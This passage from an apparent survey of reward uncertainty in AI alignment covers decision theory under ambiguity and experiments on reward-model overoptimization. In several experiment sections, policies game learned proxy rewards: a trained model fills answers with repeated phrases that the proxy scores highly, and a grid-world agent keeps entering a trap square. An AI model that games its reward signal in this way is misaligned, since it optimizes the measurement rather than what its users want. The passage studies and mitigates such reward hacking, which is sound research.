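The best lottery does not beat the learned one, so this margin, taken for the learned lottery over the best one, averages at least zero. Averaging the bound over people and responses then limits the distortion to at most (β / 2) / F. This limit is 1.1 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. Gölz and colleagues proved that no method using one comparison per person has a lower worst-case distortion.

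The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably, because occasional mistakes reveal how strongly they care. In the Pell Grant example with β = 5, high-income students are nearly indifferent and choose to leave the grant out only 56% of the time, while low-income students almost always want it mentioned. Overall, 55% of comparisons favour mentioning the grant, and mentioning it is the better policy on average. When choices are more reliable, at β = 50, only 26% of comparisons favour mentioning it, and Nash learning leaves it out.

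Brodkey and colleagues avoid part of the conflict by giving different groups different lotteries. Their algorithm, GLHF, learns from one comparison per person and allows the groups to overlap. With enough data, it achieves the same bound for every group at once, measured against that group's own best lottery, which goes further than helping only the worst-off group. Small groups still require a large dataset, because the error for each group depends on the number of people sampled from that group. For a group with 1% of users, the dataset must be about 100 times as large as the one needed for the whole population to reach the same accuracy.

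In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, as when people are grouped only by demographics for a matter of individual taste, no algorithm can improve on the worst-case bound. Different lotteries also can't help when everyone has to receive the same answer, such as a single summary written for a divided committee.

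## Whether there is reason to be averse to uncertainty about one's own objective

When several reward functions are true of different people, an agent can be cautious for the sake of whoever would do badly. That reason does not apply if only one function is right. The expected-utility argument then implies that the agent should give response A, since correct scores already account for risk. A designer who still wants the agent to be cautious needs another reason. Some of the proposed reasons would apply even if the reward posterior and the scores were exactly right, while others are objections to the posterior or the scores themselves.

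### Known and unknown odds

One defence of caution appeals to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Its premises are that people can reasonably dislike betting at unknown odds and that an agent's odds on its own reward function are unknown in this sense. If both are true, the agent can reasonably favour policies whose returns depend less on those odds.

Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known evidence for this dislike in 1961. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a version in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People are indifferent between black and red, but they prefer any bet on the first urn to any bet on the second. No probabilities fit these choices, because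 black and red in the second urn would each need a probability below one half, yet the two must sum to one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility. If a bettor thinks that between 40% and 60% of the balls in the second urn are black, each bet on that urn has a lowest expected win of $40, compared with $50 for the first. They derive this rule from axioms. They weaken independence, so that a preference between two options only has to survive mixing with a third option whose result doesn't depend on the state of the world. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Together with some standard requirements, these axioms hold exactly when a person maximises

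min over P in C of E_P[utility],

where C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions.

For a learned reward, each P is a distribution over reward functions. If C contains only one distribution, the rule is to maximise expected utility. If C contains every distribution over the plausible functions, the rule is maximin. CVaR also fits if C contains the limited reweightings of the posterior that its imaginary opponent can choose. The lower quantile doesn't fit, because mixing two equally good responses can lower it.

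Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A smooth model of decision making under ambiguity*, replace the minimum with a weighted average. Applied to rewards, their agent maximises

E_r[ φ( return(π, r) ) ],

where the outer average is over the reward posterior and φ is an increasing function. If φ flattens out as returns rise, the agent is averse to ambiguity. With φ(x) = −exp(−x / β), the best policy in the example with three responses gives A with probability (4 + 0.405β) / 24, up to a maximum of 1, and B otherwise. The agent gives A 34% of the time at β = 10 and always gives it once β is above about 49. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches the maximin agent's one in six. Klibanoff and colleagues describe the maxmin model in general as a limiting case of theirs, with infinite ambiguity aversion.

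Both theories permit caution, but Ellsberg's choices support less of it than designers usually want. People don't penalize bets on the urn with known proportions. If a designer trusts the posterior's probability of a quarter for r4 as much as the known number of black balls in the first urn, 50, then C has one member and the agent should give A. The argument therefore supports protection against a set of posteriors, as in Ruan and colleagues' method, more than it supports applying CVaR to a single trusted posterior.

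The smooth model allows aversion even when there is only one posterior, because it treats ambiguity as a feature of a person's beliefs and ambiguity aversion as an attitude. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, uses two variations on Ellsberg's experiment to argue that the model doesn't separate the two. The model's defenders deny that the experiments show this.

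### Refusing free information

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that people would be embarrassed by their Ellsberg choices if they saw the consequences. In their example, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on "black or yellow" might win with a probability of only 1/3, so a cautious bettor prefers "red or yellow". If the bettor then learns that the ball isn't yellow and may choose again between red and black, black has a probability of at least 1/3 but red could have a probability of zero, so the bettor switches to black.

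Al-Najjar and Weinstein find a problem with each way of handling this reversal:

- **Not foreseeing it.** The bettor may pay a small fee for the later choice, planning to pick red, and then pick black. They end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when they could have had the same bet for nothing.
- **Foreseeing it.** The bettor refuses to find out whether the ball is yellow, even if the information is free.
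- **Sticking to the plan.** The bettor discards the probabilities that would cause the switch. Their choices then depend on sunk costs. Suppose a bettor must pay in advance to win 10 if the ball is yellow. At a price of 3 they pay and later bet on red, but at a price above 3.33 they don't pay and later bet on black. The information and the remaining choice are the same in both cases.

An agent that maximises CVaR can have the same problem, even with a single posterior. Suppose the agent has to choose one response without randomising, and α = 0.2, so the tail is the worst 80% of the posterior. Response A has the highest CVaR, 3.75. Someone then offers to reveal, for free, whether r1 is right. If it is, the agent will give A and score 10. If it isn't, the probability of r4 rises to a third, the CVaRs of A, B and C become 1.7, 2.7 and 3, and the agent will give C. This plan returns 10, 3, 3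 and 3 under the four functions, so before the agent learns the answer, the plan's CVaR is 3.44. That is lower than the 3.75 it gets by choosing A without the information, so the agent would turn down the offer.

Free information never lowers the expected return of an agent that maximises the average. It doesn't hurt a maximin agent either if it only rules out some of the functions on the agent's list, because raising the lowest return within each part of the list can't reduce the lowest return overall. It can hurt agents whose objectives are a compromise between these two.

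Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that a bettor who turns down information does so because being able to keep to a plan is sometimes worth more than knowing more, not because of an aversion to information itself. Siniscalchi points out that information can't hurt people who can commit themselves, because they can always commit to ignoring it. On this view, a theory of ambiguity can have any two of three properties: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, people carry out their plans, and their choices depend only on what is still possible.

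This defence suits machines better than people, because a designer can fix a policy before any information arrives. An agent committed to giving A whatever it learns keeps its CVaR of 3.75. But after learning that r1 is wrong, it will still give A, even though C is the best choice by its own objective under the updated posterior. An agent that replans whenever it receives new comparisons has no such commitment.

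Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, objects that a plan has to agree with later preferences only in the situations the planner foresees. In Hill's example, an investor is waiting for the results of a drug trial. The company might report only whether the drug performed badly, or it might publish everything or nothing. If she expects one particular kind of report, consistency restricts the set of probabilities she can start with, and the restricted set doesn't produce the Ellsberg choices. Hill concludes that people refuse information only when accepting it would mean losing other information they had expected to receive. A designer could apply this by fitting the set C to the questions the agent will be able to ask. CVaR doesn't allow this, because α and the posterior already determine its set.

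The charge of inconsistency therefore gives designers a reason to avoid CVaR in agents that keep learning, though it doesn't prove that ambiguity aversion is irrational.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why people make Ellsberg's choices. In everyday life, whoever offers a bet can often manipulate the odds, so people have good reason to be suspicious. They then carry this habit over to experiments in which nobody can rig the urn. A learned reward falls somewhere between these cases, because no opponent sets its errors, but a search for the highest score tends to pick the responses whose scores are most overestimated.

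### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value, and take that estimate at face value, should expect disappointment. Suppose three responses all have a true reward of zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With 16 responses, the highest estimate is 1.8 on average, and with 100 it is 2.5.

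The usual statistical argument for an uncertainty penalty is that an agent should reduce each estimate in proportion to its uncertainty. The agent chooses the highest estimate, which tends to be too high, and the excess tends to be greater where the errors are larger. These premises are true of raw estimates, but an agent that maximises expected utility uses posterior means, which already account for the errors.

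Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, and an estimate x has an error variance of s². The posterior mean is

m + (x − m) · v / (v + s²).

This formula pulls less reliable estimates further towards m. The table compares the formula with a penalty of one standard deviation of the error, for m = 0 and v = 1.

| Response | Estimate | Error variance | Posterior mean | Estimate minus penalty |
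|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H | −2 | 4 | −0.4 | −4 |
| K | −1 | 0.25 | −0.8 | −1.5 |

The posterior mean and the penalty both rank G above F, although F has the higher estimate. But if the agent must choose between H and K, the posterior mean ranks H higher and the penalty ranks K higher. When every option looks worse than average, an unreliable estimate is probably too low, but the penalty still lowers the option's score, as it does for any unreliable estimate.

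Choosing the response with the highest posterior mean doesn't lead to disappointment on average. The evidence determines which response the agent chooses, and that response's posterior mean is by definition its expected true reward given the evidence. The expected disappointment is therefore zero whatever the evidence is. With three responses, v = 1 and s² = 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20, while the posterior mean and the true reward of the chosen response both average 0.60. Smith and Winkler call this kind of Bayesian adjustment "disciplined skepticism".

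The curse is weaker when the true values are far apart, because errors are then less likely to decide which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler corrected their figures for this effect in 2007, but the pattern remained.

The remedy requires the right prior. If the designer assumes v = 1 when the true variance is 0.25, the agent will expect an average reward of 0.47 from its choice but receive 0.19. Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one published a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a co-author of the later article. This method estimates the variation in true values from the whole collection of options, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

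Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, describe a case that seems to call for risk aversion. Of three responses, the one with the lowest true reward also has the least reliable estimate. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy estimates and optimised a policy for each set. The policy did worse than choosing at random in 39% of cases when they ignored the variances of the estimates, and in 0.15% when they took the variances into account. When the noise variance s² is much larger than the prior variance v, using the posterior mean is almost equivalent to their rule of dividing by the variance, because v / (v + s²) is then close to v / s². A risk-neutral agent with a sensible prior could therefore have avoided much of the damage.

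Uncertainty penalties may work in practice because they make up for a poor posterior. Hahami and colleagues suggest that when developers tune the weight on the variance freely, it may be compensating for miscalibration. That is a good reason to use a penalty until someone builds a better model, but the weight should then depend on how wrong the model tends to be and fall as the model improves.

Defenders of permanent pessimism can correctly answer that no prior will include every way a reward model can fail. But a penalty based on the posterior's spread, like BROIL's, does not protect against failures that the posterior leaves out.

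### Severe and irreversible losses

Designers also defend caution by arguing that a large mistake does more harm than an equally large success does good, or that the mistake can't be undone. Both claims are often true, but they leave open whether the right response is to be averse to uncertainty or to score the outcomes differently.

If −10 is too mild a score for the harm A does under r4, the expected-utility remedy is to lower that score. This has a different effect from making the agent risk-averse, as a case without uncertainty shows. Suppose r4 is known to be right and the only alternative to A scores −15. With the original scores, the agent gives A, and making it more risk-averse doesn't change this because the scores are known. If the designer lowers A's score to −20, the agent gives the alternative. A designer who approves of that change was concerned about the severity of the harm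 and should adjust the utility.

A risk-neutral agent that plans ahead can take irreversible harm into account, because the harm affects its return over time. Suppose the agent answers ten times and learns after the first answer which function is right. If A's harm lasts for only one answer, the expected total is 86 for starting with A and 84 for starting with B, so the agent should start with A and switch to B if r4 turns out to be right. But if using A once under r4 makes every later answer score −10 as well, the expected total for starting with A falls to 50, and the agent should start with B, a cautious choice that is due only to the harm being permanent.

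Some attitudes to risk are harder to build into the scores. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two travellers, Pat and Matt, who have the same dislike of waiting at the airport and the same dislike of missing a flight. Pat arrives three hours early and Matt arrives one hour early. If Pat is avoiding the stress of arriving with little time to spare, that stress is part of the outcome and belongs in her utility. But she may think that securing a tolerable result is a better way to get what she wants than gambling on a good one. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends attitudes of this second kind as rational.

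### Acting for someone with their own attitude to risk

Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, puts this attitude into a function w that rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. With a policy's possible returns listed from lowest to highest, x₁ to xₙ, its value is

x₁ + Σ w( P(return ≥ xᵢ) ) · (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n.

The agent starts with the lowest return and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function w of the probability p of getting at least that much. If w(p) = p, the value is the ordinary mean. If w(p) = p², the values of A, B and C are 1.25, 2.25 and 3, so the agent chooses C. CVaR is the case where w(p) is zero up to p = α and then rises in a straight line to 1. Developers who set α and λ in BROIL are therefore choosing an attitude to risk, and they need to explain whose attitude it is.

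One answer is that an agent representing someone should adopt that person's attitude to risk, and most people are risk-averse. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people chose between safer and riskier lotteries. Depending on the condition, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse, 13–29% were risk-neutral and 6–15% sought risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues set out three positions, taken from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, on whether an agent should copy its user's attitude to risk. On the deferential view, the agent must adopt the user's attitude as far as possible. On the permissive view, it may act on any reasonable attitude, including its own. On the third view, some external standard determines the right attitude, which might be risk neutrality.

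Deferring to the user's attitude to risk seems right for an assistant that sends emails in the user's name, but less convincing for a self-driving car whose owner likes to speed. Even a well-meaning agent may find that deferring to this attitude conflicts with giving the user the outcome they want. For example, someone who avoids every risky investment may reach retirement with much less money, which is the outcome they feared. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Buchak argues that people who decide for others whose attitudes they don't know must adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable.

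These arguments don't directly apply to uncertainty about a reward function. The lotteries in Holt and Laury's experiments paid amounts of money that participants could value for themselves, whereas an agent may be uncertain about wishes that its user often knows. If r4 describes the user, response A is a bad answer from the user's point of view rather than a gamble, so the user's attitude to risk is irrelevant.

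People face a gamble when deciding whether to use an agent that might misunderstand them. Their attitude to that risk could reasonably determine how cautious the agent should be, but a designer would have to ask about it directly, because someone who invests boldly may still want an assistant to check before it deletes files.

If users do hold such attitudes, deference supports an aversion to reward uncertainty that better modelling wouldn't remove. Deference also implies that an agent should be risk-neutral, or even risk-seeking, for users who want that. A single α for everyone is hard to defend on this basis, except as a default for users whose attitudes the developer doesn't know.

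### The parallel with moral uncertainty

Philosophers have debated the similar problem of how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Each theory ranks actions, and some also measure how much better one action is than another. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend maximising expected choiceworthiness. An action's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for doing it according to a theory, and the rule averages this across theories, weighted by the probability that each is correct. If reward functions replace theories, this average is the posterior mean reward.

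Their main argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty the same way as empirical uncertainty. A designer who accepts expected utility for ordinary risks then has no reason to make an exception for uncertainty about goals. But by the same argument, anyone who thinks Buchak is right about ordinary risks can be just as risk-averse about moral theories. The parallel suggests that the two attitudes should match, but doesn't show which attitude is correct.

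It does make clear how much depends on comparing scales. A theory that treats lying as slightly wrong and one that treats it as monstrous may have no common unit. Averaging then has no definite meaning, and a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the average even if it is very unlikely to be true. Risk-averse rules don't escape this problem, because they also compare scores across theories. Rescaling r4, which changed the risk-neutral agent's choice, also changes the maximin agent's policy:

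| r4 multiplied by | Response with the highest mean | How often the maximin agent gives A (otherwise B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0% |
| 1 | A | 17% |
| 10 | B | 35% |

Raising the stakes under r4 moves the risk-neutral agent away from A, r4's worst response, but moves the maximin agent towards A. B now scores 60 under r4, so the maximin agent can give A more often before r4 becomes the worst case.

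For theories that can't be compared directly, MacAskill and colleagues propose rescaling them so that all of them have the same variance in their scores for the options. In the example, the agent still gives A if it maximises the average of the rescaled scores. Maximin gives A 39% of the time, because the rescaling also sets each function's average score to zero. Like rescaling every reward function to run from 0 to 1, this method treats all the theories as having equal stakes.

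Learned rewards are easier to compare with one another than moral theories are, because they are usually guesses about the same person's preferences and the Bradley-Terry formula gives them a rough common unit. A designer who lacks even that unit needs to settle the scale before choosing an attitude to risk.

### Lasting attitudes and temporary corrections

If the agent's posterior is correct and its scores fully reflect how bad each outcome is, neither the optimizer's curse nor the possibility of severe or irreversible losses is a reason for caution. Penalties based on these arguments correct for errors in the posterior or the scores, so designers should reduce them as their models improve. Ambiguity aversion may be a permanent attitude, but in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory it has no effect once the agent has a single probability distribution it can trust. The parallel with moral uncertainty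 adds no independent support for aversion.

The strongest case for a lasting aversion to uncertainty about one's own objective is that the people an agent serves would want it to be cautious about misunderstanding them. This case depends on facts about those people that comparisons between responses don't supply, and on accepting Buchak's view that it can be rational to care about the spread of possible results as well as their average. Someone who rejects that view can still build an agent that asks questions, avoids permanent mistakes and distrusts surprisingly high scores, since an agent with a good model would do all three to maximise expected utility.

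## Whether uncertainty penalties reduce overoptimization in experiments

If an uncertainty penalty is a correction for errors in the reward model, researchers can test it by optimizing a policy against a learned reward, with and without the penalty, and comparing the true quality of the results. In most of these tests, the penalty reduced overoptimization. But averaging several reward models often produced much of the benefit, and the size of the gain depends on when each policy stops training.

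### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that most later experiments use. Their gold reward model had six billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy. The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy has a gold score of zero, the scores follow these formulas:

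- Best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a measures how much the policy gains from optimization at first, and b measures how quickly further optimization undoes the gain. In best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a / (2b), where it equals a² / (4b). Halving b therefore doubles the peak score and lets a developer optimize twice as far, measured by d, before the score starts to fall. In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b · d.

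For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence depends only on the number of responses:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6. The formula then predicted the gold scores well for n up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10, which is better evidence for it than a close fit to data they had already seen.

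Larger proxies allowed higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Beyond that, more data helped, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score in best-of-n sampling grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992). Under either formula, each tenfold increase in data raises the peak by no more than the previous one did, which is one reason to look for other remedies.

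Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, both fitted the results well, so the rise and fall of the score is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

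Ordinary noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the expected gold score, though by less than the proxy scores suggest, as with the optimizer's curse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxies' errors must have a different distribution or arise in some other way. For example, a few responses might have very large errors, or a proxy might consistently overrate some feature, such as length. An ensemble can detect such errors if its members do not all make them.

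### Five reward models instead of one

Coste and colleagues repeated this design with open models and added ensembles. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their main proxies 44 million and their gold model seven billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same comparisons. The proxies differed only in the order of their training data and the random starting values of their final layer. To reflect how often real raters disagree, they reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the data.

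One best-of-n experiment, with up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts (a KL divergence of 8.4), compared three rules for combining the scores of a reward model ensemble: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus half the variance. All three raised the final gold score above the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to overoptimization, but using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

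In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules only reduced overoptimization after 3,000 training steps without a KL penalty. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, this took a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced the policy's performance. Further tests with 35% of the labels reversed, and with 10,000 training steps, gave similar results.

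The researchers also tracked the variance among the five proxies' scores for the policy's responses. With noisy labels, this variance rose about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean score, but only about 20% when they subtracted a tenth of the variance from the mean. This suggests that maximising the mean does push the policy towards responses that some proxies overrate. However, any method that penalises variance will tend to keep it low, even if the responses are no better, so the gold scores are more important evidence.

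With an ensemble, developers also do not have to pick a single proxy, which they cannot do reliably. Among the five single proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while some with lower losses did. Ordinary accuracy tests would therefore not have identified the safest proxy. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth member usually added little.

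A higher gold score does not guarantee a correct answer. When Coste and colleagues asked for the airport nearest Seattle, the policy trained by reinforcement learning on a single proxy gave a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. The policies trained with the two cautious rules gave less repetitive answers, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of Seattle. A policy this small will make factual mistakes under any objective, but a gold model that does not detect them will not penalise them.

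### Averaging and pessimism

Unlike a single reward model, a penalised ensemble averages several models' scores, which cancels some of their errors, and lowers the score where the models disagree. A risk-neutral agent would also want the average, since it estimates the posterior mean reward. Only the penalty for disagreement is pessimistic, so the case for it depends on how much it improves on the ensemble mean.

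Coste and colleagues make this comparison for several sizes of reward model, all trained on noisy labels. The table shows how often the response obtained with each ensemble had a higher gold score than the one obtained with a single reward model.

| Method and size of each reward model | Ensemble mean | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million parameters | 57.7% | 61.3% |
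| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging alone accounts for between two thirds and 95% of the margin above 50% in best-of-n sampling, but less than half of it in reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can change the policy much more, so it finds responses whose scoring errors are too large for an average of five scores to cancel.

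These win rates are also easier to interpret than the percentage gains in gold score, which depend on the gold model's zero point. The 75% gain came from the 44-million-parameter proxies, whose cautious ensembles won only about 58% of comparisons in best-of-n sampling.

Yang and colleagues used the same design to test their Bayesian reward model, which estimates uncertainty from the weights of a small adapter. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy 70 million and the gold model seven billion, and they also drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With an ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses grew. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation gave considerably better results, and the variance may have worked slightly better. Averaging across models can't explain this improvement, because it came from a single reward model. An ensemble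 without a penalty also did much better than the ordinary proxy, and adding the penalty improved it further.

Yang and colleagues present these results as curves and don't state the size of the gains. They claim a similar benefit in reinforcement learning in their conclusion, but their results cover only best-of-n sampling. They also give an example of reinforcement learning going badly wrong without a penalty. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, one overtrained model filled most of its answer with phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

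Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, separates averaging from pessimism more sharply, though in small simulated worlds instead of language models. An agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 10. On the way it can repeatedly enter a trap square that earns an observed reward of 4 but counts against it under the true objective. The agent has five estimates of each action's value and ratings from three simulated annotators. It divides the mean value μ by a factor that grows with the standard deviation of the estimates, σ₁, and that of the ratings, σ₂:

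score = μ / (1 + k · (σ₁ + σ₂) / 2).

| Agent | Average trap visits |
|---|---|
| One value estimate, no discounting | 16.2 |
| Five estimates, no discounting | 14.8 |
| Five estimates and annotators, no discounting | 13.5 |
| Discounting for annotator disagreement only | 9 |
| Discounting for disagreement among estimates only | 4 |
| Discounting for both | 0 |

Averaging achieved almost nothing here, while discounting removed nearly all of the trap visits. But Singha had programmed one annotator to rate the trap squares erratically, so disagreement among the annotators marked the traps by design. Real annotators might all make the same mistake, and then they would not disagree. The agent that discounted for both kinds of disagreement had a true return of −4.0, which was much better than the −19.8 of the agent with one estimate but still negative. It had learned to avoid the trap better than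 it had learned to do the task. The trap counts are not entirely reliable, since Singha gives two different figures, 10 and 274, for the discounting agent on the largest grid.

The formula also has a problem with negative values, because dividing a negative number by a larger factor raises it. An action worth −6 with a factor of 2 scores −3, which beats an action certain to be worth −4. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes a positive value. Subtracting a penalty instead of dividing avoids this reversal.

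Singha also tested the method on simulated walking robots. In one task, agents trained by standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110, the level Singha had chosen to represent stable walking. The lower return is an improvement only if that level accurately represents stable walking.

### Final scores and peak scores

Coste and colleagues' main reported gains compare gold scores at the end of optimization, when the scores of the single-model policies may already have fallen. This comparison overstates the penalty's value to a developer who knows when to stop. Suppose a single proxy follows Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25. Its gold score peaks at 1.0 at about 150 responses per prompt and falls to 0.8 at 12,500. A penalised ensemble that reached 1.0 and stayed there would score about 26% higher at the end, but the developer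 could get the same score from the single proxy by drawing only about 150 responses.

Wang and colleagues compared peak gold scores instead when they tested robust regret with GRPO. The ensemble's peak was slightly higher with a variance penalty than without one, which fits the view that pessimism helps beyond the effect of averaging. But ordinary GRPO had a higher peak than either.

Comparing peaks has the opposite bias, because a developer can find the peak only by measuring true quality during training. The case for a penalty is strongest when nobody can do this. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold scores of policies trained with the cautious rules stayed close to their best through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so a developer using those rules would have lost little by stopping too late.

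The same problem affects the choice of penalty weight. Coste and colleagues chose a variance weight of 0.5 because it gave the best gold scores in best-of-n sampling, and they chose each method's KL coefficient the same way in their main reinforcement-learning comparison. A developer without a gold model could not do either. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable weights worked well, so the exact value may not have mattered much in their experiments. However, the right variance weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer with a different reward model cannot simply copy theirs.

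Zhang and colleagues show one way to choose the strength of a penalty without a gold model. Their method, AdvPO, is more cautious when its ellipsoid of plausible reward weights is larger. They tried four sizes and looked for one that gave the highest reward on validation prompts while keeping uncertainty from growing late in training. If the learned reward is the only one available, this procedure still relies partly on the score that the penalty is meant to correct, but checking uncertainty gives some protection.

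### Larger models and human judgement

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to make ensembles practical for larger models by training several small adapters on one frozen model instead of several complete reward models. Adapters trained from different random starting points gave scores too similar to measure uncertainty well, so they changed the training objective to make the adapters differ.

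They stack the adapters' matrices into one large matrix A and encourage a high value of

(nuclear norm of A) / (Frobenius norm of A).

The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is high when the matrix's rows point in many different directions. For two single-row adapters whose rows have equal length, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. During reinforcement learning, the method subtracts from the reward a multiple of the standard deviation of the adapters' scores, measured relative to the average for earlier responses.

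Zhai and colleagues tested an uncertainty penalty on summarization, with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, and on question answering, with a policy and reward model of seven billion parameters each. They report that the penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimization. The gold score is less convincing for question answering than for summarization. For summarization, the training comparisons had been relabelled with a six-billion-parameter gold model, so that model's scores were correct by definition. For question answering, the reward model was trained on human choices, and the gold model was a separate one with only three billion parameters. The researchers chose it because it had been trained on more data, but a gap between its scores and the reward model's could come from errors in either model.

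Zhang and colleagues also began with a gold-model test. Their policy and proxy had seven billion parameters, and their gold model had 13 billion. They reversed 30% of the labels and used no KL penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning with PPO overoptimized in both dialogue and summarization, while AdvPO kept the gold score high.

They then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the policies' responses directly, without a gold model. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. The table shows how often AdvPO won and lost on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarization prompts. Most of the remaining comparisons were ties.

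| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |
| Per-response penalty from the last layer | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |
| Per-response penalty from three smaller reward models | 43.0%, 30.5% | 77%, 20% |
| Per-response penalty from five adapters | 65.5%, 19.0% | 84%, 16% |

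AdvPO's large advantage over PPO in summarization came mostly from its reference responses. When PPO had them too, AdvPO's lead fell from 57 points to 16, and AdvPO without references lost to AdvPO with them by the same margin as standard PPO did. In dialogue, where the references were of more mixed quality, AdvPO led PPO by about 10 points whether or not PPO had them. The leads over PPO with references, 16 points in summarization and 10.5 in dialogue, are the best measure of the uncertainty penalty's effect, but each is slightly less than two standard errors.

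Zhang and colleagues also tested a per-response penalty, based on last-layer uncertainty, against PPO. The penalised policy won 33.5% of the dialogue comparisons and lost 27.0%, and in summarization it won 50% and lost 30%. The gain is little more than one standard error in dialogue and more than two in summarization. Averaging across reward models cannot explain these gains, because the penalty requires only one model.

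In both tasks, the last-layer penalty beat the three-model ensemble by a wider margin than it beat PPO without an uncertainty penalty, which suggests that the penalised ensemble was no better than unpenalised PPO. Zhang and colleagues gave each member of the ensemble three billion parameters so that its total size would be similar to that of the single seven-billion-parameter reward model. Coste and colleagues instead compared ensembles of five full-sized reward models with a single one. If memory is limited, a developer may do better with one large reward model and a lightweight estimate of its uncertainty than with several small models.

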